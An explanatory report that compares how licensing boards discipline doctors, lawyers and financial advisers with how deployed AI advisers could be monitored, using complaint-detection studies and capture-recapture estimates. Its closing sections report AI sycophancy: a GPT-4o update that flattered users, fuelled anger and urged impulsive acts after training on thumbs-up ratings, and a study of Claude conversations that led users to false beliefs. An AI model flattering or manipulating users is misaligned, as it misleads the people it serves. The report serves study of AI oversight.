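# What professional discipline systems teach about monitoring AI advisers after release

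## How professions are disciplined, and what changes when the adviser is an AI

Professional discipline is the process by which an authority restricts or ends a qualified practitioner's right to work. In the United States that authority is usually a state licensing board, which also admits people to the profession. Other countries call it a regulator or a council. Most boards are complaint-driven, meaning that they open a case only when somebody reports a problem.

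AI now gives some of the advice that people used to seek from doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. An "AI adviser" is any deployed AI model that gives a person advice on their own medical, legal or financial situation, whether or not it was sold for that purpose. The provider is the company that makes the model and can change or withdraw it. The deployer is the hospital, firm, agency or app that offers the model to its own users. When an AI adviser starts to do harm, somebody has to notice and decide what to do. Professions have had to do the same with human advisers for well over a century, with mixed results.

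### Why states license professions

Most people cannot judge the quality of a diagnosis, a contract or a pension plan, and often they still cannot years later. Economists call such services credence goods because the buyer has to take their quality on trust even after the purchase. A patient who recovers does not know whether the treatment helped, and a client who loses in court does not know whether a better lawyer would have won. Reputation therefore drives out bad doctors more slowly than bad restaurants, and the client may have risked health, savings or liberty on the advice.

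States license professions because clients cannot recognise bad advice. Entrants need a degree, a pass in an examination and usually a period of supervised work. Licensing also includes a power to remove practitioners, because an examination passed at 28 is weak evidence about practice at 60. However, states rely on the same clients to report bad advice.

### One complaint, from intake to appeal

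Suppose a doctor tells a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, that he can safely take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The combination raises the risk of internal bleeding, and the patient ends up in hospital. His daughter writes to the state medical board.

Anyone can file such a complaint. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*, boards also hear from other boards, health professionals, government agencies and health care organisations. Staff first check that the doctor is licensed in the state and that the conduct could violate its Medical Practice Act, the statute that defines unprofessional conduct. Another doctor then reads the complaint and advises on whether it describes improper practice. The daughter's complaint might well end there, since boards leave most ordinary negligence to the malpractice courts.

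If the consultant recommends continuing, investigators request the patient's chart, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. They might find that the doctor gave the same advice to five other patients on warfarin and never looked at their medication lists, which would show a pattern rather than a single mistake. A second consultant, or a panel made up mostly of professionals, then decides whether the evidence justifies charges.

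The board's lawyer can send the doctor a private letter of warning or a formal charge. A charge usually leads to a negotiation, in which lawyers for the two sides draft an agreed order that sets out some facts and a sanction. The board then votes on the order. Both sides have reasons to avoid a hearing, which is expensive for a board short of money and brings the doctor unwanted publicity.

Without a deal, the case goes to a hearing that resembles a trial. American law treats a professional licence as property, so the doctor has a right to notice and a fair hearing before losing it. In most states, the board's lawyer must show that the violation more likely than not occurred; some require clear and convincing evidence. Often one panel of board members decides what happened, whether it was a violation and what the sanction should be. Elsewhere, an administrative law judge hears the evidence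 and proposes findings, but the board makes the final decision. The doctor can appeal to a state court, which defers heavily to the board's findings of fact and can overturn a sanction but cannot increase it.

The daughter gets no money from any of this. Compensation comes from a separate malpractice suit. The Federation of State Medical Boards cautions that malpractice claims are an unreliable measure of competence, partly because insurers sometimes settle claims whether or not they are valid. Some boards still open an investigation once a doctor reaches a certain number of settlements.

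The full disciplinary process can take years. For conduct that threatens patients with immediate harm, such as sexual misconduct or practising while drunk, boards can order an emergency suspension and investigate afterwards. Most of the people making these decisions are working members of the same profession, and critics have long accused them of leniency.

### Four sanctions and the predictions behind them

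The Federation of State Medical Boards lists eleven categories of board action, including administrative measures over unpaid fees. Four of them provide most of the protection for patients, and each of those four makes sense only if the board expects the doctor to behave in a particular way afterward.

| Sanction | What happens to the doctor | What the board has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | Receives a warning and keeps a full licence | The doctor is competent now and will not repeat the lapse |
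| Probation with conditions | Practises under the board's monitoring for a set period, on terms such as a course, a reviewer who reads the charts, or a loss of prescribing rights | The doctor is safe for as long as the conditions hold |
| Suspension | May not practise for a set time, or until certain requirements are met | The doctor is unsafe now, but training or treatment could change that |
| Revocation | Loses the licence and can no longer practise in that state | No realistic condition would make the doctor safe |

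The warfarin doctor could receive any of the four sanctions. If he was covering for two absent colleagues and has since installed software that checks for drug interactions, a reprimand may be enough. If he never learned about the interaction, a pharmacology course and a year of chart review fit better. If an untreated illness is clouding his judgement, that points to suspension. If he altered the charts after the complaint arrived, no course will help, because the problem is dishonesty.

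Boards can wrongly predict how a professional will behave, most easily when they place conditions on a licence. One Tennessee doctor who had lost the right to prescribe controlled drugs then sold prescriptions under his partner's name. The condition matched his earlier offence exactly but did not address the disposition that led to it. Even revocation applies only within one state, and many boards will consider an application for reinstatement.

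Law and financial advice use the same general scheme, run by different bodies. A state's highest court usually has the power to discipline lawyers, and investigators working for the court or the bar bring the cases. Revoking a lawyer's license is called disbarment. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body under federal oversight, while investment advisers register with the federal securities regulator or a state. Finance relies less on complaints than medicine does. Examiners routinely visit firms, and a brokerage must supervise its brokers and report customers' complaints about them.

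### What carries over to a model, and what does not

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Eric Bressman and three colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reproduces their comparison. Models would take technical tests of defined competencies instead of board examinations, and would go through a supervised pilot in an accredited health system instead of a residency. "Digital boards" would receive complaints and could put a model on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models.

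The parallel is neat, and on paper almost everything has a counterpart. The difficulties appear once a model has users.

A hypothetical health-advice model gives 1,000,000 answers a month, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. Users report 4% of those, which makes 40 complaints. A faulty update then doubles the harmful answers to 2,000 a month; among other errors, the model now wrongly tells people on warfarin that they can take ibuprofen. A doctor with the same false belief would endanger only his own patients, and his colleagues probably have different blind spots, but every copy of the model makes the same errors. If a disciplinary process took a year to reach a decision, the model would give about 12,000 extra harmful answers in the meantime.

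A fix can spread as fast as the fault. A developer can replace every copy of a model with a corrected version in an afternoon, while no disciplinary board has retrained a whole profession that quickly. A fast response therefore matters far more with models than with doctors.

A harder problem is knowing whether an AI adviser is still the one that was tested. Licensing relies on the person who passed the examination being the person who now sees patients. A provider can change a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its standing instructions or its search tools without changing the product's name or telling users. Earlier test results and complaints can then describe a product that no longer exists. Bressman and his colleagues propose rerunning updated benchmarks every year, alongside regular reporting of clinical performance. If a model changes every few weeks,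 an annual test would miss most of the versions people used.

AI advisers are in one respect much easier to monitor than doctors, because providers and deployers can keep the full text of each conversation. Most of what a doctor says in the consulting room goes unrecorded, except in the doctor's own note. With full transcripts, reviewers can sample answers at random and have experts grade them without waiting for a complaint. No medical board has had a comparable record. But the logs usually contain only the advice and not the outcome, since a user who was harmed is unlikely to return to the chat and report it. They also contain intimate information, and the company whose product is under examination holds them.

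Discipline works on doctors partly because they fear losing income and standing, long before any board acts. A model has no livelihood to lose, so deterrence has to reach the provider and the deployer. The provider's incentives conflict, because it can lose customers through a public scandal or by withdrawing a popular product. The model's lack of a livelihood also removes one reason for delay. Much of the procedure in the warfarin case exists to protect an innocent person from ruin. Withdrawing a model version for two weeks on thin evidence ruins nobody, although the provider has legal rights of its own and some users will lose help they depended on.

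Doctors also work among people who can recognise a mistake. A nurse may question an order, and a pharmacist who sees warfarin on a patient's record may stop the sale of ibuprofen. Some states require doctors to report colleagues, though loyalty keeps many from doing it. When someone consults an AI adviser alone, nobody else sees the answer, and the user may not spot a mistake because he asked about something he did not know. For AI used in hospitals, the Bressman proposal would have each health system's AI governance committee track quality locally and switch off a model if it fell below a threshold, but nobody does this for someone alone at home.

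Responsibility is also more scattered than in the warfarin case, where the daughter knew whose name to put on the form. Penn LDI points out that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it, and third parties may add plug-ins, with no clear line of accountability among them.

Some providers publish their models' weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, alter it and offer it to others, and the provider cannot recall those copies. Revoking a doctor's licence bars that doctor from practising, but withdrawing an open model shuts down only the provider's own service while other copies keep running.

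### The argument over licensing AI advice

Nobody in this debate has a firm figure for how many people already take personal advice from AI. *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, a lawyer's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says millions of Americans now ask AI questions they once took to professionals, but this is an impression rather than a count. Its explanation is plausible, since professionals can be hard to reach. A lawyer may not answer emails, and a paediatrician may have no appointments for some time. Legislators have noticed, and Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that state legislatures had more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, 33 of which had become law across 22 states by the end of July. There is no comprehensive federal framework.

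The most developed case for licensing comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. Its *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a template bill for state legislatures. The institute argues that people will use AI for health care whatever the law provides, so the state can only choose whether they do so under supervision. It also argues that shortages and waiting times already cause harm, which delay prolongs. Under the bill, companies would hold the licences. They would need malpractice-equivalent insurance and could start with a two-year provisional licence. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

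Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, examines a later draft. If the state missed the 90-day deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its sworn statement. Any rule that materially narrowed what an AI provider may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The draft would also cap non-economic damages for companies in the provisional scheme, and the physician named as medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for the AI's output. Bihorac argues that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask for an explanation, whereas this licence would bind a company while software made the decisions.

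The bill also has a gap in its coverage of AI advisers, which its critics mention less often. Under the August version, AI that offers options or possible diagnoses directly to a patient, who then decides what to do, needs no licence unless the condition is critical or time-sensitive. The scheme probably wouldn't cover the faulty warfarin answer. Licensing would apply mainly to systems that act, for instance by prescribing, and most of the advice people now get from chatbots would still not require a licence.

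Organised medicine opposes licensing AI as a practitioner. The headline of the American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* continues "Not AI", and a resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March sought model legislation against independent licences for AI "providers". Health workers quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, a report by the AFT union, expect such licences to weaken patient protections. The American Medical Association accepts, though, that AI may take on clinical functions. Its October framework, as described by Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, would require supporting evidence and sustained performance for the clinical tasks an AI agent performs. According to Nonalgorithmic, the framework calls this "licensure", and a footnote defines the term as authority to operate in a defined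 capacity, not a licence to practise medicine.

Doctors have an obvious interest in keeping AI out of their market, and the Cicero bill names protectionism as a danger. Companies that would gain from a damages cap also have a stake. Neither group's interest settles whether a given system is safe.

Other lawmakers would rather forbid the advice than license it. Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to offer therapy and has limited AI to administrative and supplementary support, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A New York bill went much further. It would bar chatbot operators from giving substantive advice in law and the other licensed professions if a human giving the same advice would need a licence,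 according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026). Meanwhile, prosecutors are testing existing statutes. *Character flaw*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, describes a Pennsylvania lawsuit as the first enforcement action to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without a licence.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New York’s Wrong State of Mind for AI* gives the main objection to a ban, which is that it would hurt people with low incomes most, since many of them cannot pay a professional and would go without advice. This is the strongest point on the permissive side, but it depends on each person's realistic alternative, because a fairly good model may be better than no advice but worse than a doctor. Restrictions on what a chatbot may tell people also raise free-speech problems. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov.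 Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that New York's governor cited them in November when she rejected a much milder measure, a duty to warn users that AI output may be inaccurate.

*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, on the website of CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises a proposal that would place duties on the organisations that build and deploy AI for professional purposes instead of licensing the algorithm. The duties are accuracy testing, human oversight, record-keeping, and liability for foreseeable harm. This seems the sounder starting point for monitoring after release, because those organisations hold the logs and can change the model. Somebody would still have to decide what level of performance is acceptable. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's report whether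 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows.

The question of who decides has already come up in Utah, where the state is running a pilot in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. In November the pilot was still running, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.

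## How much harmful advice complaints miss

The detection rate of a complaint-driven system is the share of harmful advice that comes to the attention of someone who can intervene. Researchers cannot calculate this rate from complaint files alone, because the files omit people who never complained. They have to find harm independently of complaints, then check how many of the people harmed had complained.

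### Matching hospital records to complaints

In New Zealand, trained reviewers read a representative sample of 6,579 medical records of patients who left public hospitals in 1998. They looked for adverse events, which are unintended injuries that came from the care rather than the illness and left some disability. They found 850. They considered 315 of these preventable and 124 serious, meaning that the patient died or was permanently disabled. Forty-eight were both serious and preventable.

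The researchers then obtained all 398 complaints about hospital stays that year from the Health and Disability Commissioner, the national ombudsman for patients. They matched the two sets of records by hospital number, date of birth, sex and date of injury, and compared the clinical details to confirm that the complaint concerned the same stay. Seven patients appeared in both sets, and three of them had suffered an adverse event. So 3 of the 850 adverse events (0.4%) had led to a complaint, as had 2 of the 48 that were serious and preventable (4%).

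One patient who did not complain was an elderly woman taking too high a dose of diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water. She arrived at the hospital dizzy and vomiting, with very low sodium, and stayed for eight days. An AI adviser could easily make a similar dosing error, and the user might well think its effects were part of the illness.

New Zealand had made it easy for patients to complain by letter or free phone call, without a lawyer. The researchers allowed five and a half years for complaints to arrive, but they did not count complaints to the hospital itself or contacts with a free advocacy service. The detection rate across all routes was therefore probably higher than 4%.

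A bigger weakness is that the 4% comes from two people out of 48, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. For 3 out of 850, the interval runs from 0.07% to 1%. As a rough check, the researchers divided 110 complaints about severe, preventable injuries by an estimated 4,800 such injuries nationwide and got 2.3%.

This uncertainty affects any estimate of harm based on complaints. Suppose a provider receives 40 complaints in a month about seriously harmful answers. If the detection rate is 4%, there were 1,000 such answers. If it is 14%, there were about 280, and if it is 0.5%, there were about 8,000.

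### Lawsuits and no-fault claims

Most other studies of this kind use compensation claims instead of complaints. The best known is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered patients treated in New York State hospitals in 1984. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched a random sample of 31,429 patients with statewide malpractice claims. Reviewers attributed the injuries of 280 patients to negligence, and 8 of those patients had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim.

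In the same study, there were an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims statewide, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. Dividing claims by injuries gives 13%, which overstates the detection rate because most claims in the sample came from patients whose care the reviewers did not consider negligent. Those claims did not correspond to any of the 27,179 injuries. Dividing reports by harm gives a detection rate only if somebody has checked that the reports are about that harm.

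New York had many lawyers and lawsuits, so Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study in two less litigious states. They found 161 negligent injuries in 14,700 records from 1992, four of which had led to a claim.

Few injured patients claim compensation even where they don't have to sue, so the delay and expense of a lawsuit may not fully explain why people stay silent. New Zealand's public insurer compensates injured patients without a lawsuit. Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, reviewed the same 1998 hospital records and identified 210 injuries that qualified for compensation. Only 6 of those patients had claimed, or 10 under the insurer's more generous view of what qualified. They also cite a review from Denmark, which has a no-fault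 system too, in which 2 of 209 patients with a potentially valid claim had made one.

| Where and when | Harm found in records | How patients could report it | Share reported | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1998 | 48 serious, preventable injuries | Complaint to the ombudsman | 4% | 0.5–14% |
| New York, 1984 | 280 negligent injuries | Malpractice claim | 1.5% | 0–3.2% |
| Utah and Colorado, 1992 | 161 negligent injuries | Malpractice claim | 2.5% | 0.1–4.9% |
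| New Zealand, 1998 | 210 injuries that qualified for compensation | No-fault claim | 2.9% | 1–6% |
| Copenhagen, one surgery department | 209 potentially compensable injuries | No-fault claim | 1% | 0.1–3.4% |

The intervals overlap, and every estimate is below 5%. Any one formal channel probably detects a few percent of serious harm in hospitals. The table has no data on legal or financial advice, or from outside hospitals.

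Many patients probably never learn that their care injured them, and those who believe it did often don't complain. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, a survey in the Norwegian city of Tromsø, covers 1,116 people who believed they had suffered an adverse medical event. Of these, 41% had considered complaining, 28% had complained orally and 11% had complained in writing. Old and poor patients are especially likely to stay silent, so the complaints are also a skewed sample.

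### What happens to a complaint after it arrives

Most complaints to American medical boards end without public action. Allensworth and Gallagher, in a critical study of professional discipline in the United States, report that about 2% lead to public discipline, but the figure comes from a state audit of Georgia's medical board and covers only that state. For lawyers, they cite an estimate that about 5% of complaints lead to any sanction.

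Two older studies of medical boards found somewhat higher sanction rates. Bovbjerg, Aliaga and Gittler (2006), in *State Discipline of Physicians*, studied six state boards for the federal health department. The boards closed about 14% of cases at intake and almost two-thirds after an investigation, usually because there was too little evidence. They dropped or settled almost another 20% before a hearing and held a hearing in about 1.5%. Almost 5% of complaints led to some sanction. The researchers had picked these boards partly for their reputation for good administration, so the average board may well do worse.

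For *Consumers, Complaints, and Professional Discipline* (1993), Jost, Mulcahy and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 complaints from the public that Ohio's medical board had closed in 1990. Jost was a member of the board and could read its confidential files. The board had sent 92% of the complaints for investigation or staff review, but only seven of the 200 (3.5%) ended in formal discipline. In another 32 cases the complainant got an informal remedy, such as a reduced bill, missing records or a letter of caution to the doctor.

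Complaints about substandard care were the least likely to lead to action. They made up 120 of the 200 complaints, and the daughter's letter to the board about her father's warfarin would have been among them. Leaving aside the misuse of controlled drugs, only two of these allegations led to a charge, an agreed sanction or even a letter of caution.

Cost explains much of this. To revoke a licence for incompetence, a board usually has to prove a pattern of negligence through expert witnesses. Three of the six boards that Bovbjerg and colleagues visited said that a recent contested case of this kind had cost $100,000. Boards therefore look for something easier to prove, such as a doctor's failure to disclose required information when renewing a licence.

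Boards also often fail to act when the evidence comes from hospitals or insurers. Allensworth and Gallagher report that a doctor with ten malpractice payouts has only a 33% chance of board discipline, and that more than half of doctors disciplined by their hospitals face no board sanction. Both figures come from 2007 and 2011 reports by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

Public Citizen has since updated the numbers, using the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. Oshel and Steinbrook report in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* that 9,837 doctors had at least five malpractice payouts on record by the end of 2023, and 75% of them had never faced any board action. Hospitals and similar bodies had restricted the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. Of these,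 48% had no board action on record, slightly below the earlier figure of "more than half". Among the 933 doctors whose peers had called them an immediate threat to health or safety, 46% had no board action on record.

The hospital figures are more damning than the payout figures. A surgeon in a risky specialty can accumulate payouts through bad luck, but a hospital that restricts a doctor has usually looked at the doctor's work. The figures may even make the boards look more responsive than they were, because they count any board action at any time, including action over something unrelated.

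### What the state rankings cannot show

Public Citizen also ranks the boards by their rate of serious actions. Oshel and Steinbrook counted revocations, suspensions and other measures that clearly limit a doctor's practice. Between 2021 and 2023, Ohio's board took an average of 1.82 serious actions a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors, while Indiana's took 0.17. The national rate was 0.81.

The ranking assumes that doctors are equally likely to be incompetent or dishonest in every state, so that any difference comes from the boards. That is roughly plausible for Ohio and Indiana, which are neighbours. It is hard to believe that Ohio's doctors are eleven times worse than Indiana's.

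But the ranking compares boards only with each other. Nobody has counted the dangerous doctors, so Ohio might be catching 50% of its own or 5%, and it would come first either way. Oshel and Steinbrook also don't count probation as a serious action, since they consider most of its conditions unenforceable, so a board that relies on probation will look lax. Some of the numbers are fragile too. Indiana's rate rests on 16 actions in three years, and Pennsylvania's main medical board went from 30 serious actions in 2021 to none in 2023. Some boards filed reports at least two months late, which can distort the most recent figures.

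In Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, John Harris, a gynaecologist who studied earlier data from the same register, acknowledges that nobody knows the right rate of discipline, but says no state should want to be at either extreme. Ranking AI providers by how many model versions they had withdrawn would have the same problem, because the provider with the most withdrawals might have the worst models or might be the only one looking for problems.

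### The objection that many complaints lack merit

Doctors often reply that boards dismiss most complaints because most have no merit. Malpractice claims offer some support for this. The Doctors Company points out in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* that reviewers found no medical injury behind 26 of the 51 claims in the Harvard study. The company insures doctors against such claims, so it has a stake in the argument, but Studdert and colleagues found similar results in Utah and Colorado, with no negligence behind 14 of 18 claims.

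However, when harm is rare, most claims can be unfounded even if injured people are far more likely to make one. In Utah and Colorado, 4 of the 161 negligently injured patients claimed (2.5%), compared with 14 of the roughly 14,500 other patients (0.1%). Negligently injured patients were thus about 26 times as likely to claim, but most claims still came from the other patients because there were 90 times as many of them.

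*Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* makes this argument with data from two large American studies and also finds a ratio of more than 20. It compares claims to a screening test for a rare disease, which can be informative even though most of its positive results are false. The objection is therefore a good reason to investigate before punishing anybody, but a system that receives mostly unfounded claims can still miss 97% of the harm.

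Complaints may also be better founded than lawsuits. In New Zealand, the researchers found an adverse event behind 64% of the 398 complaints, and most of those events were preventable. Yet in a 2001 survey, only one in ten New Zealand doctors agreed that most complaints were warranted. A closed case also doesn't prove that the complaint was baseless. Allensworth and Gallagher note that private discipline of doctors, usually a confidential letter, is eight times as common as public action.

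Unfounded complaints about an AI adviser should take less time to handle than complaints to a medical board. Ohio's investigators spent an average of ten hours on the initial investigation of a complaint, but an expert with the transcript can often see within minutes whether a model told someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen. A provider can therefore invite many more complaints than a medical board could, including weak ones.

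### From 1,000 harmful answers to one public action

The 4% reporting rate for the hypothetical health-advice model comes from the New Zealand ombudsman study. If complaints about the model led to public action at the same rate as complaints to Georgia's medical board, that rate would be 2%.

| Each month | Before the faulty update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
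| Seriously harmful answers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Complaints, at 4% | 40 | 80 |
| Public actions, at 2% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

So 1,000 seriously harmful answers produce 40 complaints and about one public action. After the update, a regulator watching only public actions would see about two a month instead of one, which can easily happen by chance. The jump from 40 complaints to 80 is much easier to notice. Monitoring should therefore use complaints as they come in, before anyone decides which deserve a sanction.

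The provider's 40 complaints about harmful answers would arrive mixed with complaints about other subjects, though. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, a study of primary care clinics in Singapore, counted 1,816 complaints from about 1.68 million visits in 2021, of which only 17.5% concerned clinical matters. With the same mix, the provider would also receive about 190 complaints on subjects such as billing or failed log-ins.

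This multiplication is only an illustration. The 4% comes from serious injuries in New Zealand hospitals in 1998. The 2% comes from complaints of every kind to an American board, including complaints about rudeness and fees, and a complaint about a serious injury might be more or less likely than average to lead to public action. Nobody has followed one set of injuries from complaint to public action. If the reporting rate is between 0.5% and 14%, and the rate of public action is between 2% and 5%, then 1,000 harmful answers a month would lead to between one action every ten months and seven a month.

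### Estimating the unseen total from two sets of reports

Capture-recapture can estimate the total amount of harm from reports alone, provided that they come from two independent sources. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If 4% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 4% of the fish in the lake.

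Harmful answers can take the place of the fish. Say that users report 40 of the month's harmful answers, and that pharmacists and emergency doctors separately report 50. Two answers appear on both lists. Users therefore caught 2 of the 50 that the professionals found, or 4%, and if they caught 4% of all harmful answers, the total is 1,000. In general, if the two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and share *m* of them, the estimated total is:

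*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

One month of data is too little for a reliable estimate. If the lists shared one case instead of two, the estimate would be 2,000; if they shared three, it would be 667; and if they shared none, there would be no estimate. Over a year at the same rates, the lists would contain 480 and 600 cases and share about 24. The estimate would still be 1,000 a month, with a 95% interval of very roughly 700 to 1,600. That is a far better basis for a decision, but if the provider changes its model every few weeks, the estimate would average over many versions.

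The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. But a user who ends up in intensive care is more likely to appear on both lists than one with a mild reaction, and a pharmacist may tell a customer to complain. Either effect increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If people treat the two channels as alternatives, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

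Ohio's files contain signs of both problems. In 120 of the 200 public complaints, the complainant had also contacted another person or organisation, such as a medical society or a hospital. Yet when Jost and colleagues checked 126 reports of malpractice settlements and judgments, they found none in which the patient had also complained to the board about the incident. If 4% of those patients had complained, there should have been about five. Perhaps people who sue see no point in complaining as well. With no overlap between these two lists, the formula could not have produced a usable total.

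Estimating how much harmful advice complaints miss also requires recognising when two reports concern the same case. A conversation number would make it easy to match reports about an AI adviser, but a pharmacist who hears about a chatbot's advice from a customer will rarely have one.

### What is known about AI advisers

No detection rate for harmful AI advice appears to have been published. The hospital studies are a poor substitute, partly because they started with injured patients, whereas a review of chat logs starts with harmful answers. Some of those answers injure nobody, because the user ignores the advice or a pharmacist steps in, and people seldom complain when they have not been injured. The detection rate per harmful answer could therefore be lower than in hospitals, even if injured users complained just as often. On the other hand, pressing a report button beside an answer takes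 less effort than writing to an ombudsman.

A provider with full logs could measure the rate for itself. But if one answer in every 1,000 were seriously harmful, copying the New Zealand method exactly would require experts to read about 48,000 answers to find 48 harmful ones, and the provider could expect only two of those to have drawn a complaint.

Estimating the two numbers separately would be cheaper. Experts could grade 20,000 answers picked at random and find, say, 20 seriously harmful ones, which would put the monthly total of such answers between 600 and 1,500. They would also check every complaint against its transcript, to avoid the mistake that is easy to make with the New York ratio. If 40 complaints were about seriously harmful answers, the detection rate would be roughly 3% to 7%. The provider would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the report button or began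 to serve a different group of users, since either could change how many people complain.

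## Collecting complaints from users

Clients complain only if they recognise that the advice was bad, feel harmed by it, know where to report it and are willing to do so. Most cases fail at least one of these conditions. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people who get a seriously harmful answer from the health-advice model realise that something was wrong. Of those, 200 feel harmed, 80 know where to complain and 40 do so. The intermediate numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a reporting rate of 4% can arise without any single large obstacle. A better complaint form alone would still leave most cases unreported. If all 200 people who felt harmed knew where to complain, and half of them did, the provider would get 100 complaints and miss the other 900 harmful answers.

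### Clients who call poor advice good

In 2011 ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, studied 64 cases of retirement advice. The clients were real people who had sought advice and found their own advisers. ASIC's analysts graded the advice against benchmarks developed with a group of industry and consumer representatives. They rated 39% of it poor, 58% adequate and 3% (two cases) good. Poor advice lacked the reasonable basis that the law required.

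The clients were much happier with the advice. InvestSMART reported that 86% called their advice good, 5% called it poor, and 81% trusted it "a lot". ASIC's announcement doesn't give these percentages but confirms that clients rated even poor advice highly. By these figures, at least 16 of the 25 people with poor advice thought it was good, because 55 clients called their advice good and only 39 had advice that was adequate or better.

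Many of the faults were omissions. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last, and some advisers left out debts. A client who doesn't know that a retirement plan should cover these things won't notice when they are missing. In a larger study of 306 pieces of pension advice from 2005, ASIC had also found that clients were "rarely able to detect bad advice" (*Survey finds quality of advice on super still needs improvement*).

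People may be somewhat better at spotting errors in health advice from a chatbot, at least when asked to look for them. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations, five of which contained advice that the researchers considered inaccurate. Participants rejected the inaccurate advice 58% of the time. Depending on the conversation, between 11% and 36% of them called it accurate. That share was lowest for heartburn and highest for a headache with disturbed vision, which can be a sign of a stroke.

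Accuracy was also the strongest predictor of trust in that survey, so users do notice quality to some extent. But the researchers explicitly asked respondents whether each answer was accurate, and people using a chatbot alone get no such prompt. Also, no clinician had checked the researchers' labels.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) tested whether people notice bad advice while they are using it. In the experiment, 31 people discussed stocks with two versions of an AI adviser, one extroverted and one conscientious, and then ranked the stocks. Their rankings agreed less with an expert's after they talked to the extroverted version (a correlation of 0.12, against 0.26), yet they trusted the extroverted version more. The model was small and is now old, and with so few people the difference in advice quality could be due to chance. Even so, the adviser's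 friendly manner seems to have affected people's trust more than the usefulness of its advice did.

### Why a harmful answer can get a thumbs-up

Many chatbots invite users to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives the provider far more feedback than complaints do. In April 2025 this feedback helped mislead OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not.

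OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more common. For an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

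Before release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the standard test results were good, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about a day.

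User feedback had helped to cause the problem, but it may also have helped to reveal it, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. The flattery was conspicuous, though, and regular users could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier, which someone who asks only once about taking warfarin with ibuprofen can't do.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this was true across subject areas.

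The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already occurred. Ratings were again above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". So users do give an assistant lower ratings for harm they notice, but people who have adopted a false belief don't realise it is false.

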